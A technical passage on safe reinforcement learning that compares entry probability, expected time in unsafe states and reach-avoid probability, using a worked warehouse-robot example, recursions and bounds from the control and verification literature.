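Staying in G forever is also harder to analyse because the agent fails if it leaves G infinitely often, and the calculation has to account for this. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reduces a broad class of control problems to either reaching a set once or reaching it repeatedly. For general state spaces, it gives a full dynamic-programming solution to the first problem but only a partial one to the second.

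A simpler way to close part of the gap is to require the agent to be in G at a fixed time. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, distinguish two versions of reach-avoid. In the first, the agent must hit G at some step within the horizon. In the second, it must be in G at the final step, having avoided U until then. The second version suits a robot that has to be at the dock when the lorry leaves, and a robot that delivers early and then moves among pedestrians fails it. Hoshino and Nakahira note that plain avoidance is the special case of the second version in which G is the set of all safe states.

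The minimum-cost version also minimises a quantity such as battery use. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse vehicle that must get to a loading dock without hitting workers. In states from which some policy can achieve the threshold q, their agent minimises cost subject to that threshold. In other states, it tries to raise the reach-avoid probability. Training could again produce a robot that never moves, because staying still uses hardly any battery. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent with too little information about the target may settle for staying near its starting point.

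### Three recursions

Unlike N, the signal that an episode is clean is not a sum over steps but a product:

1[s₀ ∉ U] · 1[s₁ ∉ U] · … · 1[s_T ∉ U]

The product of the indicators 1[sₜ ∉ U] over an episode is 1 if every state is safe and 0 otherwise. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, show that its expected value can be computed by backward recursion. If the current state is unsafe, the product is 0 regardless of later states. Otherwise, the first factor is 1 and the product equals that of the remaining steps, whose expected value depends only on the next state. They also represent the complementary event, entering an unsafe state, by the maximum of 1[sₜ ∈ U] over the episode, and prove that the recursions for the product and the maximum give probabilities that sum to 1 at every state and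 step.

With E for the average over the agent's next action and next state s′, the three quantities obey these equations:

| Quantity | On U | On G | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time, v(s) | 1 + E[v(s′)] | E[v(s′)] | E[v(s′)] |
| Entry probability, p(s) | 1 | E[p(s′)] | E[p(s′)] |
| Reach-avoid probability, w(s) | 0 | 1 | E[w(s′)] |

The recursion for expected time continues through U because every further step there adds to the total. The recursion for the entry probability stops at U because nothing the agent does afterwards can undo an entry. The recursion for the reach-avoid probability stops at both U and G.

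For a finite horizon, the values also depend on the number of steps left. With no steps left, v and p are 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, and w is 1 on G and 0 elsewhere. Each application of the recursion then adds one step.

These equations evaluate a given policy. If the algorithm instead picks the action with the lowest entry probability at every state and step, it finds what Abate and colleagues call a maximally safe policy. Such a policy always exists when the number of available actions is finite. For the warehouse robot, it would mean staying in the bay, but the calculation is still useful because if even the safest policy has an entry probability above δ, no policy can meet the limit.

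A controller sometimes has to act to keep a system safe. In the main example of Abate and colleagues, a controller must keep the temperatures of two rooms within a range, but it can heat only one room at a time. Both rooms lose heat to their surroundings and are subject to random disturbances, so the controller has to keep choosing which one to heat. This is a hybrid system because it combines continuous quantities, such as temperature, with discrete modes, such as which heater is on. The work grew out of *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues, 2006), which had already treated safety verification as an optimal control problem.

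### Charging for the first entry only

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the entry probability came into use through the constrained MDP. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined the risk of a policy as the probability that the agent enters a fatal state, whereas "risk" in this field had usually meant the variance of the return. The aim was to find the best policy whose risk was below a user-chosen threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the idea further, with "error states" in place of fatal ones.

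Their central step is to express the risk as an expected total cost. Entering an error state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the undiscounted total cost is 1 if the agent ever enters an error state and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is therefore the probability of entering an error state, and limiting that probability to δ gives a constrained MDP with budget δ.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does the same with two artificial states. An agent that becomes unsafe first passes through a state with cost 1, then stays forever in a state with cost 0.

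Both constructions assume that unsafe states are final. This is reasonable for a walking robot that falls over, but the warehouse robot can leave the pedestrian zone and continue working. For such a robot, the designer can add a violation flag, one bit in the state that records whether the robot has entered U, and assign a cost of 1 only at the step where the flag changes. The expected total cost is again the entry probability, and the robot still earns rewards for later deliveries. Hoshino and Nakahira use a similar method for reach-avoid. They make G and U absorbing, so the agent can never leave them, and include the remaining time in the state. The reach-avoid probability then becomes an ordinary sum of rewards.

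Geibel's formulation and many later ones discount the reward but not the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that when reward and risk have different discount factors, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. They therefore allow policies that depend on the history of the episode.

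### A worked example with five states

Suppose the warehouse has five locations: an aisle where the robot starts, a crossing, a pedestrian zone, a loading dock and a charging bay. The zone is the only unsafe state and the dock is the only target. Under a fixed policy, the robot moves as follows:

- From the aisle, it goes to the crossing with probability 0.9 and to the charging bay with probability 0.1.
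- From the crossing, it goes to the dock with probability 0.8 and strays into the zone with probability 0.2.
- In the zone, it stays for another step with probability 0.75 and returns to the crossing with probability 0.25.
- Once at the dock or in the bay, it stays there.

The horizon is infinite. The expected time in the zone is 0 from the dock and from the bay, because the robot never leaves either. The other equations are:

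v(aisle) = 0.9 · v(crossing)

v(crossing) = 0.2 · v(zone)

v(zone) = 1 + 0.75 · v(zone) + 0.25 · v(crossing)

Substituting the second equation into the third gives v(zone) = 1 + 0.8 · v(zone), so v(zone) = 5. Then v(crossing) = 1 and v(aisle) = 0.9.

The entry probability is easier to compute because p(zone) is fixed at 1. It is 0.2 from the crossing and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from the aisle. For reach-avoid, w(dock) is 1 and w(zone) is 0, so w(crossing) = 0.8 and w(aisle) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

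| State | Expected time v | Entry probability p | Reach-avoid probability w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Crossing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Zone | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the aisle, the robot stays out of the zone with probability 0.82 but makes a clean delivery with probability 0.72. The difference of 0.10 is the probability that it goes to the charging bay and never delivers anything. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the probability of reaching a goal equals 1 minus the risk only if every episode ends in either a goal or an error state.

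In another 18% of episodes the robot enters the zone first and reaches the dock afterwards. It therefore eventually reaches the dock with probability 0.9, but the reach-avoid probability excludes this 18%.

Two changes to the example show where each recursion stops. First, suppose the robot stays in the zone with probability 0.95 instead of 0.75 at each step. The expected time in the zone, starting from the aisle, rises from 0.9 to 4.5 steps, but the entry and reach-avoid probabilities stay the same.

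Second, the robot could operate with the original zone but leave the dock after each delivery and return to the crossing for another load. The reach-avoid probability from the aisle is still 0.72, because its recursion stops at the dock. But the entry probability from the crossing becomes 1, because the robot has a 0.2 chance of entering the zone on every trip and the trips never end. From the aisle, the entry probability becomes 0.9 and the expected time in the zone is infinite. Even over ten deliveries the change is large, since a robot starting from the crossing has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing them all without entering the zone. A reach-avoid probability for one delivery is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a whole shift.

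### Why the infinite horizon needs the least solution

In the original example, the values at the dock and the bay came from common sense, because the recursion alone does not provide them. For the bay, it gives only p(bay) = p(bay), which any number satisfies. Setting p to 1 in all five states also solves every equation, although it would mean that a robot in its bay is certain to enter the pedestrian zone.

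The reach-avoid equations have the same problem. They still hold if w(bay) is 1 instead of 0, and w(aisle) is then 0.82. That is the probability of never entering the zone, so in this solution, a robot that goes to its bay counts as a success.

The probability of ever entering U is the least non-negative solution of the recursion. If p starts at 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, then after k rounds of the recursion p(s) is the probability of entering U within k steps. These values rise towards the probability of ever entering U. Every non-negative solution is at least as large as the starting values, and the recursion preserves that order, so the limit is the smallest solution. In the example, the process takes two rounds, with p(crossing) becoming 0.2 in the first and p(aisle) becoming 0.18 in the second.

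Discounted values avoid this problem because the discounted Bellman update is a contraction. With γ = 0.99, two guesses that differ by at most 1 differ by at most 0.99 after one update, and further updates shrink the difference toward zero. There is therefore only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. Without discounting, two guesses that differ by 0.5 at the bay still differ by 0.5 after any number of updates.

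Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, trace the problem to absorbing sets, like the dock and the bay in the example. They show that an earlier condition for a unique solution, from Ramponi and colleagues, holds only when the solution is in some sense trivial. With finitely many states, this is because the agent eventually enters U with probability 1 if the safe states contain no set in which it can remain forever.

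Stopping the iteration too early can also give a badly wrong answer. For the robot with a 0.001 chance of entering the zone at every step, the first update gives an entry probability of 0.001 and the second gives 0.001999. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 would then report about 0.002, although the true value is 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that iteration from below gives only a lower bound, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. They recommend methods such as interval iteration, which approaches the true value from both below and above.

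Another option is to discount the entry probability, replacing E[p(s′)] by γ · E[p(s′)]. This makes the update a contraction, but an entry at step t now counts as γᵗ instead of 1, so the result is a lower bound on the true risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki observe. At γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to enter the zone at step 200 has a discounted risk of 0.13 and would satisfy a limit of 0.15. Wagener and colleagues interpret the discounted value as a weighted average of the entry probabilities over different horizons, with little weight on long ones.

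For reach-avoid, the same error is cautious. Pan and colleagues use a discounted recursion to compute a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, so if the bound exceeds q, the true value does too. But the bound is too pessimistic when the target is far away. A robot that is certain to reach a dock 200 steps away without entering U gets a value of only 0.13 at γ = 0.99. Pan and colleagues therefore add a factor to compensate for the discounting.

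### The same limits in temporal logic

Computer scientists who verify hardware and software have their own notation for such requirements. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) states how likely a sequence of events must be, and programs called model checkers compute whether a given Markov model meets the statement. Its main building block is the operator "until". The formula

P≥0.9 [ safe until≤10 goal ]

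holds in a state if, with probability at least 0.9, the system reaches the goal within 10 steps and is safe at every step before that. This is a reach-avoid requirement, and Ramponi and colleagues show that its probability obeys the recursion for w. Under their definition, the system does not have to be safe at the moment it reaches the goal. If the loading dock is itself inside a pedestrian zone, arriving there counts as a success. Pan and colleagues, like Hoshino and Nakahira, rule this case out by requiring G and U to be disjoint.

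With "true" on the left, which every state satisfies, the operator only asks whether the system reaches something. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) gives an example in which a policy must reach a goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.95. An entry-probability limit has the same form, with the unsafe states as the thing to reach:

P≤δ [ true until≤T unsafe ]

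PCTL cannot directly express "always safe", because its grammar does not allow negating a statement about a whole path. A designer who wants the robot to stay safe with probability at least 0.99 has to write that its probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 0.01.

The expected-time limit needs a different operator, because E[N] is not the probability of any event. Model checkers such as PRISM provide one for expected rewards, usually written R. If each step in U carries a reward of 1, the limit becomes

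R≤d [ C≤T+1 ]

where C stands for the reward accumulated over the given number of steps.

Formulas of this kind can also contain one another, which offers a way to control what happens after the agent reaches G. For instance, the designer might accept an arrival at the dock only if the robot's risk over the next 1,000 steps is low:

P≥0.7 [ safe until (dock and P≤0.01 [ true until≤1000 unsafe ]) ]

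In the five-state example, a robot that stays at the dock meets this requirement when starting from the aisle, with a probability of 0.72. A robot that leaves for another load after each delivery does not meet it, because its risk over the next 1,000 steps is close to 1 and the dock no longer counts as a valid target.

For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, a program can usually only approximate the inner probability, so it cannot determine whether a state very close to the 0.01 threshold qualifies. Tkachev and Abate therefore compute two sets, a smaller one in which every state certainly qualifies and a larger one that contains every state that might. Using the smaller set as the target gives a lower bound on the outer probability, and using the larger set gives an upper bound.

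## How the two quantities bound each other

An episode that enters U spends at least one step there. The expected time in unsafe states is therefore the product of two factors, the probability of an entry and the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have one:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1]

Multiplying the probability of entering unsafe states by the average time spent in them after entry gives an expected time of 1 × 1 = 1 for policy A, 0.02 × 50 = 1 for B, and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for C. In the five-state warehouse, a robot starting from the aisle enters the zone with probability 0.18. If it does, it spends an average of 5 steps there, including later visits, so its expected time in the zone is 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 steps.

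The second factor is at least 1 and at most T + 1, the length of the episode. This gives a bound in each direction:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ (T + 1) · P(N ≥ 1)

The left side also follows from the union bound (Boole's inequality), by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the events are "sₜ is in U" for each step t, and their probabilities sum to E[N]. This sum counts an episode once for every unsafe step in it, so it exceeds P(N ≥ 1) by the expected number of unsafe steps after the first. The excess is zero only if no episode has more than one unsafe step, as with A and C. For B it is 0.98.

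The right side is exact only if every episode that enters U starts there and never leaves. If every episode starts in a safe state, T replaces T + 1. If the designer knows that no episode can contain more than m unsafe steps, m replaces T + 1. Over an infinite horizon there is no such bound. Starting from the aisle, the robot that keeps leaving the dock for another load enters the zone with probability 0.9, but its expected time there is infinite.

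By a similar argument, the reach-avoid probability is at least the probability of reaching G, safely or not, minus the entry probability. From the aisle this gives 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, which happens to be the exact value. Subtracting the expected time instead gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, a lower bound that holds for any probability.

### What each rule selects

Suppose a designer wants the entry probability to be at most 0.05, but the training software can only limit expected time. By the left bound, any policy with E[N] ≤ 0.05 also has P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05, so limiting expected time to 0.05 is enough to meet the designer's requirement. The table shows which of the three warehouse policies has the highest return under each rule.

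| Rule | Policies that meet it | Selected | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[N] ≤ 1 | A, B, C | A | 10 |
| P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | B, C | B | 9 |
| E[N] ≤ 0.05 | C | C | 6 |

Policy B fails the substitute constraint E[N] ≤ 0.05, although its probability of entering an unsafe state is only 0.02. If a policy's unsafe episodes average 50 unsafe steps, it meets this constraint only when its entry probability is at most 0.001, which is fifty times stricter than the designer intended.

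Using a limit on entry probability to bound expected time is also restrictive. To guarantee E[N] ≤ 1 over 100 steps this way, the designer would have to set δ = 0.01, and only C would pass. If the designer knew that no episode has more than 50 unsafe steps, δ = 0.02 would be enough and B would pass too.

The stand-in can also make a solvable problem unsolvable. If only A and B were available, B would meet the original requirement but neither would meet the stand-in. Paternain and colleagues show that this cannot happen if some policy has an entry probability of at most δ/(T + 1), which is 0.0005 here. By the right-hand bound, such a policy has an expected time of at most δ. This condition is not necessary. C has an entry probability of 0.01 but still meets the stand-in because its visits last only one step.

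### Choosing a policy at random

The designer could also have the robot pick one of the three policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. This mixture's return, expected time and entry probability are weighted averages of the three policies' values.

| Rule | Best mixture | Return | Entry probability | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[N] ≤ 1 | A always | 10 | 1 | 1 |
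| P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | A in 3.1% of episodes, otherwise B | 9.03 | 0.05 | 1 |
| E[N] ≤ 0.05 | A in 4.0% of episodes, otherwise C | 6.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Randomising removes the slack in each limit but raises the returns only slightly. The last two mixtures both have an entry probability of 0.05, but their returns differ by 2.87, almost a third of the higher return.

This loss comes from the policies that the stand-in excludes, so an engineer who measures only the policy it selects might miss the loss. In the last row, the selected policy's expected time equals its entry probability, so the union bound is exact for that policy.

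B has the same expected time in unsafe states as A and a lower return, so B is never the better choice under a limit on expected time, however loose. For any budget d between 0.01 and 1, the best mixture consists of A and C and has an entry probability of exactly d. The largest budget that keeps the entry probability within the tolerance is therefore 0.05.

### How much return the stand-in can cost

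Chen and colleagues prove a general limit on this loss. The best return under the stand-in E[N] ≤ δ falls short of the best return under P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ by at most

λ · δ · T / (T + 1)

Here λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the stand-in problem, in which Chen and colleagues require the expected fraction of safe steps to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). Their λ therefore measures how fast the optimal return falls as the required fraction rises. One step is 1/(T + 1) of an episode, so λ is T + 1 times the multiplier for the equivalent limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

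The proof uses both bounds and the concavity of the best return as a function of the budget:

1. Every policy that meets the stand-in also meets the entry-probability limit. The best return under the stand-in is therefore no higher than the one the designer wants.
2. Every policy that meets the entry-probability limit has an expected time of at most (T + 1)δ. The return the designer wants is therefore no higher than the best return with this looser budget.
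3. Going from a budget of δ to one of (T + 1)δ adds Tδ expected unsafe steps. Because the best return is concave in the budget, each added step is worth at most its price at δ. The gain is therefore at most Tδ times that price, which is λδT/(T + 1).

For the warehouse mixtures, the reward given up per unsafe step avoided is (10 − 6)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4.04, which makes λ about 404. The theorem then limits the loss to 404 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 20. This bound is correct but uninformative, since the actual loss is 2.87 and no policy earns more than 10.

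Almost all of the slack comes from the third step, which assumes that the return keeps rising at the same rate until the budget reaches 5, although it stops rising at a budget of 1. The first two steps alone give a tighter bound. The best return is 6.16 with a budget of 0.05 and 10 with a budget of 5, so the loss is at most 3.84. A designer could apply this by training once with each budget. If both runs found the best policy, the best return under the original requirement would lie between their returns.

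The theorem is more informative when safety requires giving up little return. If the policy with the highest return already meets the stand-in, λ is 0 and no return is lost. Chen and colleagues point out that for long horizons the limit is roughly λδ, and that at δ = 0 the two problems are the same. But λ depends on the tolerance δ, so reducing δ does not shrink the limit in proportion. The theorem also assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. If a neural network can only approximate every policy, the limit gains an error term, which a larger network can reduce.

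### The union bound in planning

Control engineers used this stand-in before it was common in reinforcement learning. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) wanted spacecraft to manage risk on board. Space missions often state risk as a required probability of success. For example, before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity to decide whether to correct the course.

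Existing methods for constrained dynamic programming could handle only sums over steps, so Ono and colleagues replaced the limit on the failure probability with the same numerical limit on the expected number of violations. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, ordinary backward recursion then finds the best policy, and a root-finding algorithm adjusts λ, typically in 10 to 30 iterations. They applied the method to simulated landings on real Martian terrain, with four million states at each time step. In a later survey, Wachi and colleagues adapted the argument to reinforcement learning and called the expected-time limit a conservative approximation of the entry-probability limit.

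Researchers disagree somewhat about how conservative the approximation is. Ono and colleagues call the conservatism very small in practice and cite a result that it is on the order of the squared tolerance if failures at different steps are independent. For example, over 100 steps with an independent risk of 0.0005 each, the expected number of violations is 0.05 and the probability of failure is 0.0488. But Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, describe such approximations as conservative, especially over long horizons.

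The identity at the start of this section explains how both can be right. If failures are independent, an episode with one violation rarely has another, so E[N | N ≥ 1] is only about 1.02 in the example. Failures are far from independent when a robot gets stuck among pedestrians, and for policy B the factor is 50. The factor also grows with the controller's decision rate, so a faster controller makes the approximate constraint stricter. The approximation therefore suits a lander that can crash only once better than a vehicle that can remain in an unsafe state.

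Some planners give every step its own limit. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) splits a joint requirement into individual ones, P(sₜ ∈ U) ≤ δₜ, whose tolerances add up to at most δ. Individual limits are easier to write as formulas for an optimiser, but any fixed split is stricter than E[N] ≤ δ, because E[N] ≤ δ lets the optimiser put the risk where it is most useful. If policy A always crosses the pedestrian zone at the same step, the mixture that uses A in 4% of episodes has a risk of at least 0.04 at that step, while an equal split of δ = 0.05 over 100 steps allows only 0.0005.

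Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an even stricter variant. In every state, the probability that the next state is unsafe must be at most δ divided by the maximum episode length. A robot at the edge of the pedestrian zone would have to meet this limit even if it got there only once in a thousand episodes. The variant simplifies the computation because it only removes some actions in each state, but Chow and colleagues warn that it can be much more stringent than the original constraint.

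### What discounting does to the guarantee

The left bound needs every unsafe step to count as 1. Many training programs discount the cost, and the limit then no longer guarantees the intended entry probability. Mestres and colleagues calculate by how much it can fall short. They start from the natural discounted version of the stand-in:

E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1[sₜ ∈ U]] ≤ δ/(T + 1) · (1 + γ + … + γᵀ)

With γ = 1 this is E[N] ≤ δ. For a smaller γ, each unsafe step still has a weight of at least γᵀ, so E[N] is at most the discounted total divided by γᵀ. Inserting the budget gives P(N ≥ 1) ≤ κδ, where

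κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1) · (1 − γ) · γᵀ)

The factor κ grows quickly once the episode is much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps:

| γ | Steps per episode | κ | Guaranteed entry probability for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.7 | at most 0.086 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 30 | no guarantee |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1.3 | at most 0.065 |

In the second row, κδ is about 1.5, which is higher than any probability can be. Episodes of this length are not unusual. For example, the humanoid robot that Mestres and colleagues trained makes 50 decisions per second in ten-second episodes, or 500 steps per episode. They describe their theoretical guarantees as loose compared with the safety that the robots achieved.

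However, a policy can meet the discounted limit by entering unsafe states late. Suppose a robot enters the pedestrian zone at the last step of every 500-step episode. At γ = 0.99, its discounted total is 0.0066 and the budget for δ = 0.05 is 0.0099, so the robot meets the limit even though its entry probability is 1.

Mestres and colleagues restore the guarantee by dividing the budget by κ, which reduces it to δγᵀ. Paternain and colleagues use the same budget for tasks without a fixed end, but their result guarantees safety only up to the chosen step T. For 500 steps at γ = 0.99, the corrected budget is 0.00033. An unsafe step at the start of an episode still counts in full, so this budget allows such a step in only about one in 3,000 episodes, although the designer would accept one in 20.

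For episodes of fixed length, leaving the cost undiscounted avoids the problem. But Mestres and colleagues found that training worked better with γ below 1 and a smoothed cost that also encourages the robot to keep away from the boundary of U.

### Counting only the first unsafe step

The two definitions coincide if only the first unsafe step of an episode incurs a cost. This happens when error states end the episode, or when a flag records the first violation so that later ones add no cost.

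Chow and colleagues write out the version with a flag. Let bₜ be 0 as long as the robot has not been in U before step t, and 1 afterwards. The cost at step t is

cₜ = (1 − bₜ) · 1[sₜ ∈ U]

For a six-step episode in which the robot enters U twice, the values are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In U | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Flag bₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
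| Cost cₜ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An episode cannot have its first entry at two different steps, so these events never overlap and the union bound becomes an equality:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] = P(N ≥ 1)

The pair (sₜ, bₜ) is also the state of an MDP, because the next flag depends only on the current pair. The entry probability is therefore an ordinary expected cost on a larger state space. The flag only doubles the number of states, from 25 to 50 for the five-by-five grid. The linear program and the adjustable λ apply unchanged.

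The policy may need the flag as an input, however, because the best action in a state can depend on whether a violation has already happened. Schmid and colleagues use such a flag to solve the problem exactly for a finite horizon. For each fixed λ, they compute the best policy by backward recursion on the enlarged state, and search for the smallest λ that gives the required safety. The best policy that meets the safety requirement is a random choice between two deterministic policies at the start of the episode, like the mixture of A and B above.

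In their recursion, nothing can reset the bit after a violation, so the safety term becomes a constant and the policy only minimises cost for the rest of the episode. Even before a violation, the best policy may choose actions likely to cause one if all the safe actions have high costs. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications.

A duality gap may remain if the policy cannot observe the flag. Chen and colleagues show that this gap is also at most λδT/(T + 1). Schmid and colleagues prove that the gap is zero when the policy can use both the flag and the initial random choice.

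Wagener and colleagues use an absorbing unsafe set and count entry into it only once, but they still discount it. Their measure is a weighted average of the probabilities of entering the set within each horizon h, with weights (1 − γ)γʰ. An entry at step t counts towards every horizon from t onwards, and the weights of those horizons add up to γᵗ.

### Simulators that stop at the first violation

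If a simulator ends each episode as soon as the robot enters U, the average cost is the probability of entry, even if the code and the paper still describe the limit as one on expected cost. If Safety Gym's episodes ended at the first violation, each episode's cost would be at most 1, so no policy could exceed the usual limit of 25.

The change also affects which policy training selects. Suppose policy A earns its return at a steady rate and crosses the pedestrian zone a fifth of the way through each episode. If the simulator stops at the crossing, A's return falls from 10 to about 2. B gets stuck in 2% of episodes and loses at most the return from those, so it still earns at least 8.8 if their average return is no higher than that of the rest. Under the rule E[N] ≤ 1, the designer would now select B instead of A, although the written requirement is the same.

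Early stopping acts as a hidden penalty equal to the reward the robot would have received in the rest of the episode. The penalty is therefore much larger for an entry near the start than for one near the end. If the reward is negative, for example −1 for every step until delivery, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the robot can raise its return by entering the zone early.

Such a simulator also gives the robot no experience after it enters the zone, so the robot can't learn how to leave. In a real warehouse the episode continues after entry. B would have an average cost of 0.02 in the simulator but would spend an average of one step per episode among pedestrians in the warehouse. If we know only that the entry probability is at most 0.05, the right-hand bound allows an average of up to five unsafe steps per 100-step episode.

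Unless physical damage makes continuing pointless, the designer can let each simulated episode run past the first violation and add a flag that records whether one has occurred. The fraction of episodes flagged then estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state, and the average number of unsafe steps per episode estimates the expected time spent in unsafe states.

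## Which harms each definition describes

Testing can estimate both the probability of entering the unsafe set U and the expected time spent there, but the designer still has to choose which to limit. That choice depends on how entering or staying in U causes harm.

### Crashes

Suppose a delivery drone flies for 100 steps, and U contains every state in which it has crashed. A crashed drone stays crashed, and all the damage happens on impact, so the number of unsafe steps measures only how early the drone crashed. A crash at step 10 adds 90 unsafe steps, and a crash at step 90 adds 10. The limit E[N] ≤ 0.9 therefore allows crashes at step 10 in 1% of episodes or crashes at step 90 in 9%, and training can meet it by postponing crashes instead of preventing them. The entry probability suits this case because it counts every crash once, regardless of when it happens.

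Crashes differ in severity, but the entry probability gives a scraped propeller the same weight as a collision with a person. If the drone instead incurs a single cost at impact, say 1 for a scrape and 100 for hitting someone, the expected total cost is the expected damage, and a constrained MDP can limit it. A designer who prefers probabilities can define two unsafe sets, one for each kind of crash, and set a separate limit on the probability of entering each.

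### Heat, radiation and speeding

Other harms build up with time in the unsafe state. If every second near a radiation source adds the same dose, and harm is proportional to dose, the expected harm is proportional to the expected time. In the warehouse example, policy B, with its rare 50-step stays, would meet an entry-probability limit of 0.05, while policy A, with its regular one-step crossings, would violate it, although both cause the same total exposure. Speeding is similar if each second above the speed limit adds the same risk of an accident.

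Expected time in unsafe states is a poor measure of harm when harm isn't proportional to time. Skin, for example, tolerates a brief touch of a hot surface but burns if the contact lasts. If harm grows with the square of the time, A causes 1 unit per episode on average and B causes 0.02 × 50² = 50. An expected cost can still describe this if each unsafe step has a higher cost than the last, but then the state has to include the number of unsafe steps so far. The average also doesn't show who is harmed, since A might expose many people briefly and B a few people for much longer.

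### A violation in every episode

Chen and colleagues object that a limit on the expected time in unsafe states can allow a violation in every episode. This is true of limits of one time step or more, such as the limit of 25 in Safety Gym. A smaller limit prevents it, because the probability of entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in one.

A trained agent's unsafe steps can be spread unevenly across episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to drive to a series of goals with an average cost of at most 25 per episode. One version met the limit with an average of 24.4, but 36% of its episodes went over 25. The average cost was 46 in those episodes and about 12 in the rest.

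### No reason to leave

A limit on the probability of entering the unsafe states U gives the agent no reason to leave them after it has entered. If leaving takes effort or forgoes reward, the best policy may be to stay.

One remedy is to add a limit on time. Only policy C meets both P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 and E[N] ≤ 0.5. Another option is to limit the average stay in episodes with an entry, E[N | N ≥ 1], but this works only alongside a limit on entries, because the agent could otherwise lower the average by making more short entries. Policy B's average is 50 steps, but a robot that follows A in half of its episodes and B in the other half has an average of only 1.96, because the one-step crossings far outnumber the long stays.

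A recovery requirement avoids this problem. For example, the designer can require that, from any state in U, the robot return to a safe state within five steps with probability at least 0.95. This requirement covers states that the robot rarely visits, so some training episodes should start inside U.

The designer can also end a real episode with an emergency stop. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the agent stops before a violation occurs, when it can find no action that it predicts to be safe. The stop returns the agent to its starting state, and a penalty discourages it from returning to the same situation. Stopping must itself be safe, so this approach suits a robot arm better than a lorry on a railway crossing.

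### Systems that run for a long time

Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering U at each step, and each entry lasts one step. A second robot is ten times safer. Their entry probabilities are:

| Steps | Risk of 1 in 10,000 per step | Risk of 1 in 100,000 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 |

After a million steps, the entry probability is almost the same for both robots, although one enters U ten times as often as the other. The fraction of time in U stays at about 0.0001 for the first and 0.00001 for the second, however long they run. The fraction of time therefore seems the better description for a system without a natural end.

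But if a single entry into U is a disaster, the designer needs to know the rising probability, and a rate of 0.0001 makes the robot look safer than it is. Risk also accumulates across a fleet. If 100 independent robots with the higher risk each work for 100 steps, the chance that at least one enters U is again 63%.

The expected number of entries into U is a useful compromise between P(N ≥ 1) and E[N], and it always lies between them. The count goes up by 1 whenever the robot passes from a safe state into U or starts there, however long it stays. The expected number grows steadily with running time, so a designer can state it per hour.

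### The control interval

Both measures can change with the controller's sampling interval. Suppose a robot cuts through a corner of the pedestrian zone once per episode, the crossing takes 0.3 seconds, and the sampling times are random relative to the crossing.

| Interval | Measured entry probability | E[N] | E[N] × interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 s |
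| 0.25 s | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 s |

The doubling of E[N] is easy to correct by weighting each unsafe step by its length in seconds and stating the budget in seconds. The last column shows that the average is then right at every interval, even when most crossings fall between samples.

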